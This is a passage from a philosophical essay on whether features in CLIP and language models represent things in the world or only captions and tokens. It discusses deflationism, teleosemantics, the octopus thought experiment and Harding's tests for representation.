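2. A feature exists because it lowered the loss.
3. Whatever explains why a feature exists also fixes what it means.
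4. Therefore a feature means only something about captions or tokens.

The explanation of a feature has to include what the feature responds to and how responding to that lowered the loss. If the explanation were only that the feature lowered the loss, every feature in a network would have the same explanation and so, on this argument, the same meaning. CLIP's units for Ghana and for Donald Trump would then mean the same thing, which is implausible. But the fuller explanation may have to mention Ghana itself, so a deflationist needs a reason why it can mention only captions.

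### What the loss rewards

The opening premise correctly describes how the loss is calculated for CLIP and for a language model before post-training. However, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that next-token prediction on broad data covers many different tasks. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both token prediction and a task in logic. A model might complete the sentence from memory without learning any logic. But if some predictions call for reasoning, the loss rewards reasoning as well as prediction.

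The premise that language models are trained only to predict the next token is false of finished chat assistants, because companies train them on other objectives too. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that this further training changes what the models are for. On their view, a new use doesn't change what a thing is for unless the thing is also redesigned. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy once its makers added colours and moulds to suit children. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and don't seem to have changed the basic formula since, so by this standard it is still only a water displacer. Training on human feedback redesigns a language model, which makes a chatbot more like Play-Doh.

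Their other argument also applies to models without such training. Suppose one model learned to answer questions about baseball and another learned to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the baseball model can identify who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but can't describe how to whisk an egg. The three philosophers compare the phrase "just next-token prediction" to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which treats genes as the only units of selection and so misses the organisation of genomes and organisms.

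This is a good objection to explanations that mention only the loss. It is weaker against explanations based on the objective, which includes the training data, because the two models learned from different texts. But the relevant difference between those texts is that one set is about baseball. The paper also sets aside whether language models are sensitive to meaning, so it is better evidence about what the models do than about what their features represent.

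### Whether features exist because they lowered the loss

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts stochastic gradient descent as a kind of cumulative selection, but notes the objection that the changes are not completely random because the gradient biases them. On this account, selection acts on the network's parameters. A feature persists because the weights that compute it persist, and those weights may have the values they do because of something else they help compute.

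The training loss therefore explains some features only indirectly and others not at all. A transformer trained on Othello represents discs that don't affect the next move, partly because it uses the same weights at other positions. CLIP's unit for both Philadelphia and the Philippines may exist because sharing a unit saves space. Sparse autoencoders find nameable features even in networks with random weights. Researchers can still ask what such features respond to and whether the network uses them.

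### Superfluous or ruled out

The argument depends mostly on the premise that explaining why a feature exists fixes what it means. This premise can be read as either of two claims, which Grzankowski, Keeling and their coauthors distinguish. In a superfluity argument, the training story already explains what we observe, so we don't need a richer reading. In an exclusion argument, the training story rules out the richer reading, because the system lacks a history that the reading requires. For CLIP's unit 244, superfluity would mean that we needn't suppose the unit represents Spider-Man, while exclusion would mean that the unit couldn't represent him.

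Grzankowski and colleagues write about mental states in chatbots, such as beliefs and experiences, not features. They argue that a superfluity argument must show that the training story competes with the richer explanation, so that accepting one requires rejecting the other, and that the training story is the better explanation.

They doubt that the two explanations usually compete. We can explain a person's behaviour by their neurons or by their beliefs, and most people accept both. A deflationist who treats language models differently has to say why. They also doubt that the training explanation is better. It may be simpler, but simplicity settles the question only if the explanations are otherwise equally good, and "it was trained to predict the next token" fits any output. The claim that a model can reason about people's beliefs at least predicts that it will succeed on other tasks that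 require this.

The point about competition also applies to features. A unit could detect pictures with Spider-Man captions by detecting Spider-Man, just as a smoke alarm can protect a house by detecting smoke. Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for chatbots that describe experiences. Training on people's descriptions of their experiences plausibly gives a complete explanation of this ability, and that explanation does compete with the claim that the chatbot has experiences. By the same reasoning, the pain direction in language models is poor evidence that they feel pain, though the direction can still represent pain as something that speakers express.

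Their complaint that training stories predict nothing applies less well here. The theory of word counts predicted that calendar dates would form curves, which is far more informative than saying that a model predicts tokens. But that theory attributes the circle of months to the season, so it doesn't compete with the claim that the circle reflects the season. The two kinds of explanation are more likely to compete where captions differ from the ordinary concept. The explanation from captions predicts that CLIP will connect Pepe the Frog with Russia, and an ordinary concept of Russia doesn't, so the explanation from captions is better in that case.

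### The octopus

The best-known case for exclusion comes from a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling (*The Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023), two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its replies may look sensible, but the octopus has no connection to coconuts or trees, only to signals, so the replies seem to have meaning only for the people who read them.

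A language model is in much the same position as the octopus. If the octopus has an internal state that goes with the signal for "coconut", the argument implies that this state is about a pattern of signals, not a fruit. This is the strongest form of deflation because it gives a reason why no improvement in prediction could make the state about the fruit.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and in their version the castaways may never notice that the octopus has replaced one of them. This version is harder to refute, but it no longer predicts a failure, so its conclusion depends on what meaning requires. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate. This definition doesn't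 suit features, because something can represent without a speaker's intention, as neurons in the visual cortex represent edges. The remaining question is whether any state of such a system could refer to coconuts.

Bender and her coauthors argued in 2021 that a language model's text can't be based on a model of the world or of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model could come to represent such things while learning to predict text, and that nobody has established what kind of history a system needs in order to understand. The first reply is stronger for features than for minds, since researchers can look for a representation of an Othello board and intervene on it. The second doesn't help either side much, because if we don't know which history meaning requires, we also don't know that a feature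 has the right one.

More recently, Cojocariu (2026) defends the deflationist position in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*. Cojocariu argues that theories that base meaning on selection gained credibility from the case of animals, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. Training instead selects language models for producing adequate language, and their connection to the world comes second-hand from human raters. Cojocariu concludes that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant reaches a related conclusion about whole models, arguing that they represent a class of appropriate texts constructed by their makers and do not directly represent the world.

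### Flies, food and small dark things

Cojocariu has in mind the theories known as teleosemantics. On these theories, a state means what it has the function of tracking, and it gets that function from a history of selection or learning. Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander developed early versions. Nicholas Shea's more recent version combines relations that a system can exploit, such as correlation, with a task that natural selection or learning has stabilised.

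Teleosemantics is an attempt to fix the simpler idea that a state means whatever causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for that idea. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image leads to activity in the brain. All of these cause the activity, so the simpler idea doesn't explain why it means "dog" and not "this pattern of light". The idea also leaves no room for error, because whatever caused the state would be what it meant. Under teleosemantics, a state that has the function of tracking dogs is mistaken when a fox sets it off.

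Teleosemantics ties a state's meaning to the reason the state exists, so it supports the deflationist more than any other theory of content does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training is similar enough to selection for the theory to apply. On their analogy, the function of a weight setting is what it did to lower the loss.

But a selection history can leave the meaning open, as philosophers have long argued over the frog. Certain cells in a frog's visual system respond when something small and dark moves across its view, and the frog snaps at it. Does this response mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing"? The three mostly went together where frogs evolved, and frogs with the detector ate better, so the history fits all of them. They differ over when the detector is wrong:

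| What sets off the detector | If it means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Right | Right | Right |
| An edible beetle | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A rolling lead pellet | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

The frog snaps in every row, so its behaviour doesn't settle what the signal means. Philosophers have proposed different rules for reading the history. Neander looks at what the detector has the function of responding to and, in the similar case of toads, concludes that it is small, dark, moving things. Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal. Snapping and swallowing help the frog only if the object is nourishing, so on her account the signal means food. Dretske's emphasis on information doesn't decide the case by itself, because in the frog's normal surroundings the signal carries information about all three.

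A training loss leaves the meaning of a feature ambiguous. A feature that activates on passages about Paris might represent the city, text about the city, or tokens likely to occur near the word "Paris". The loss depends on the feature only through its values on the training inputs. If two properties have the same values on all of those inputs, a feature that tracks one produces the same loss and gradient as a feature that tracks the other.

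If two properties that a feature might represent differ on some inputs, the loss favours the one that predicts the text better. An article about Paris Hilton contains the word "Paris" but continues very differently from a guidebook to the city, so training discourages a feature that only tracks the word. Training can't separate the city from text about the city in this way, because the model encounters the city only through text.

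The rules for the frog partly support the deflationist. Under Neander's rule, the feature's function is to respond to patterns in text. Millikan's rule is to ask what has to be true for the later layers to do their job well. For a model that only predicts tokens, the coming text has to be about Paris, whatever the city is like. Both rules favour "text about Paris", but neither follows from the loss, so the deflationist has to argue for a theory of content as well as an account of training.

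Making meaning depend on history also faces a well-known objection. Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", a being physically identical to an ordinary person but without that person's past. Classical teleosemantics implies that Swampman's states have no content. It also implies that if randomly generated weights happened to match those of Llama 2, the features would mean nothing, even though every probe and steering experiment would give the same results. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject the premise that a feature's origin fixes its meaning. Accepting it means conceding that experiments on a finished model can't establish content without facts about the model's past.

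*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains which content a state has within a system that already uses its states in an organised way, but not how such a system arises. An objective-based explanation of why a feature appeared and a teleosemantic account of its content therefore answer different questions, even though both refer to training.

### Reference from text alone

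Coelho Mollo and Millière use teleosemantics to dispute the octopus argument. They hold that a state refers to something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection or learning has given it the function of carrying that information.

They think language models meet the information requirement indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk and think about it because they learned about it from others. A model that learns from human writing likewise gets its information through people.

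The requirement for a function is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction a model's proximate function, and success at it is defined within language. A model may also have ultimate functions, which are what it achieves by predicting tokens, and their main candidate comes from fine-tuning on human feedback. If raters reward truthful answers, success depends on facts about the world, and a model that gives a false answer has failed at one of its functions. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where learning the rules is the most efficient way to predict moves.

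They consider CLIP a poor candidate for reference, even though it receives images, because they see no obvious way for contrastive training to give it a function that concerns the world. To show that sensory data isn't enough, they imagine a network trained on recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. The network would still only predict the next few seconds of a recording.

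This verdict is hard to reconcile with what Coelho Mollo and Millière say about games. If a network can acquire the function of tracking a board because that is the best way to predict moves, another could acquire the function of tracking Spider-Man because that is the best way to match images to captions. They need to either extend the argument to CLIP or explain why it works only for games.

Fine-tuning raises difficulties too. Raters reward answers they believe, so the function that fine-tuning gives a feature might be to satisfy raters, which is close to Cojocariu's complaint. Many features, such as Claude's emotion vectors, also seem to exist before post-training and to keep much of their pattern of activity afterwards. On the fine-tuning account, such a feature could begin to refer to something in the world while responding to almost the same things as before. A historical theory of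 content allows this, just as Play-Doh could become a toy before its recipe changed much, but no measurement of the feature would reveal it.

In a blog post about the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière still regard fine-tuning as the most straightforward route. They also take seriously the possibility that the contents of these models are partly or fully "alien", meaning that a model may track something that helps it predict text but matches no human concept. Both the generous label and the deflationary one would then be wrong. CLIP's unit for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip might be an example, unless two or three separate features just share that unit.

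### Three tests for representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns three criteria that many theories of content share into tests, without choosing between the theories. A layer's activity h should carry information about a property Z, the model should use that information, and h should be able to misrepresent Z.

A probe tests whether h contains information about Z. Its expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z that remains once h is known, so a low enough loss means that the mutual information between Z and h is high.

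To test whether a model uses the information about Z in h, researchers alter h so that every plausible probe for Z becomes less certain, while probes for all other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. If the model's output gets worse, the model was using that information. Harding requires all plausible probes because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read h. The check on other properties matters because one pattern of activity carries many kinds of information. An edit meant to remove whether a noun is singular might also disrupt the model's analysis of the whole sentence, and the resulting errors would not show whether the model used number.

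To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers could alter BERT's activity until the probes identify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving everything else alone. If BERT then classifies the sentence more accurately, it had misrepresented the word.

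Yetman's four conditions for representation don't include misrepresentation, and they require robust behaviour, not success. Someone who always holds the compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost with a good map of Toronto, but the map still represents Toronto. Yetman also uses the map to show why carrying information isn't enough for representation. The map carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses it for anything related to ink.

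Harding's tests can rule out many labels, but they can separate two readings only on inputs where the readings disagree. This limit matters for deflation. Suppose Z is "about Paris, the city", Y is "the kind of text people write about Paris", and the two have the same value on every input. Any probe for Z is then also a probe for Y. The test for use would require an edit that makes this probe less certain without changing its predictions, which is impossible.

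### Finding inputs where the readings disagree

Such inputs are easy to find if the deflationary reading is crude. If a feature represents only tokens that tend to occur near "Paris", it should respond to an article about Paris Hilton and respond only weakly to a description of the city that avoids the usual words. The comparisons with static word vectors and the changed Tylenol doses are already evidence against this reading for some features of language models.

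For CLIP, researchers could collect pictures that show Spider-Man equally large and clear but that people caption differently. Captions for comic covers usually name him, while captions for photographs of children's birthday cakes may mention only the child and the party. If unit 244 follows the captions, it should respond much less to the cakes. If it responds equally to both, "Spider-Man" is the better label, even though the unit exists because of captions. The result would matter on any theory of content because the two labels predict different responses.

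It is harder to tell whether a feature represents Paris or text about Paris. One could look for facts that most texts get wrong. Suppose nearly every text places a certain village on the wrong side of a river, and a probe decodes the same wrong location from a language model's activity. A deflationist will say that the model correctly represents what people write. An opponent will say that it misrepresents the village, as a person who had read the same texts would. Both expect the same activity and the same answers from the model, and they disagree only over whether to call this an error.

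For a model that has only predicted text, the two labels may therefore describe the same feature in different ways. They would become competing hypotheses if the model had a task that depended on the village itself, such as guiding a delivery robot there. If the model then learned from failed deliveries, and the feature came to represent the village on the correct side of the river while the texts still put it on the wrong side, "text about the village" would no longer describe what the feature tracks.
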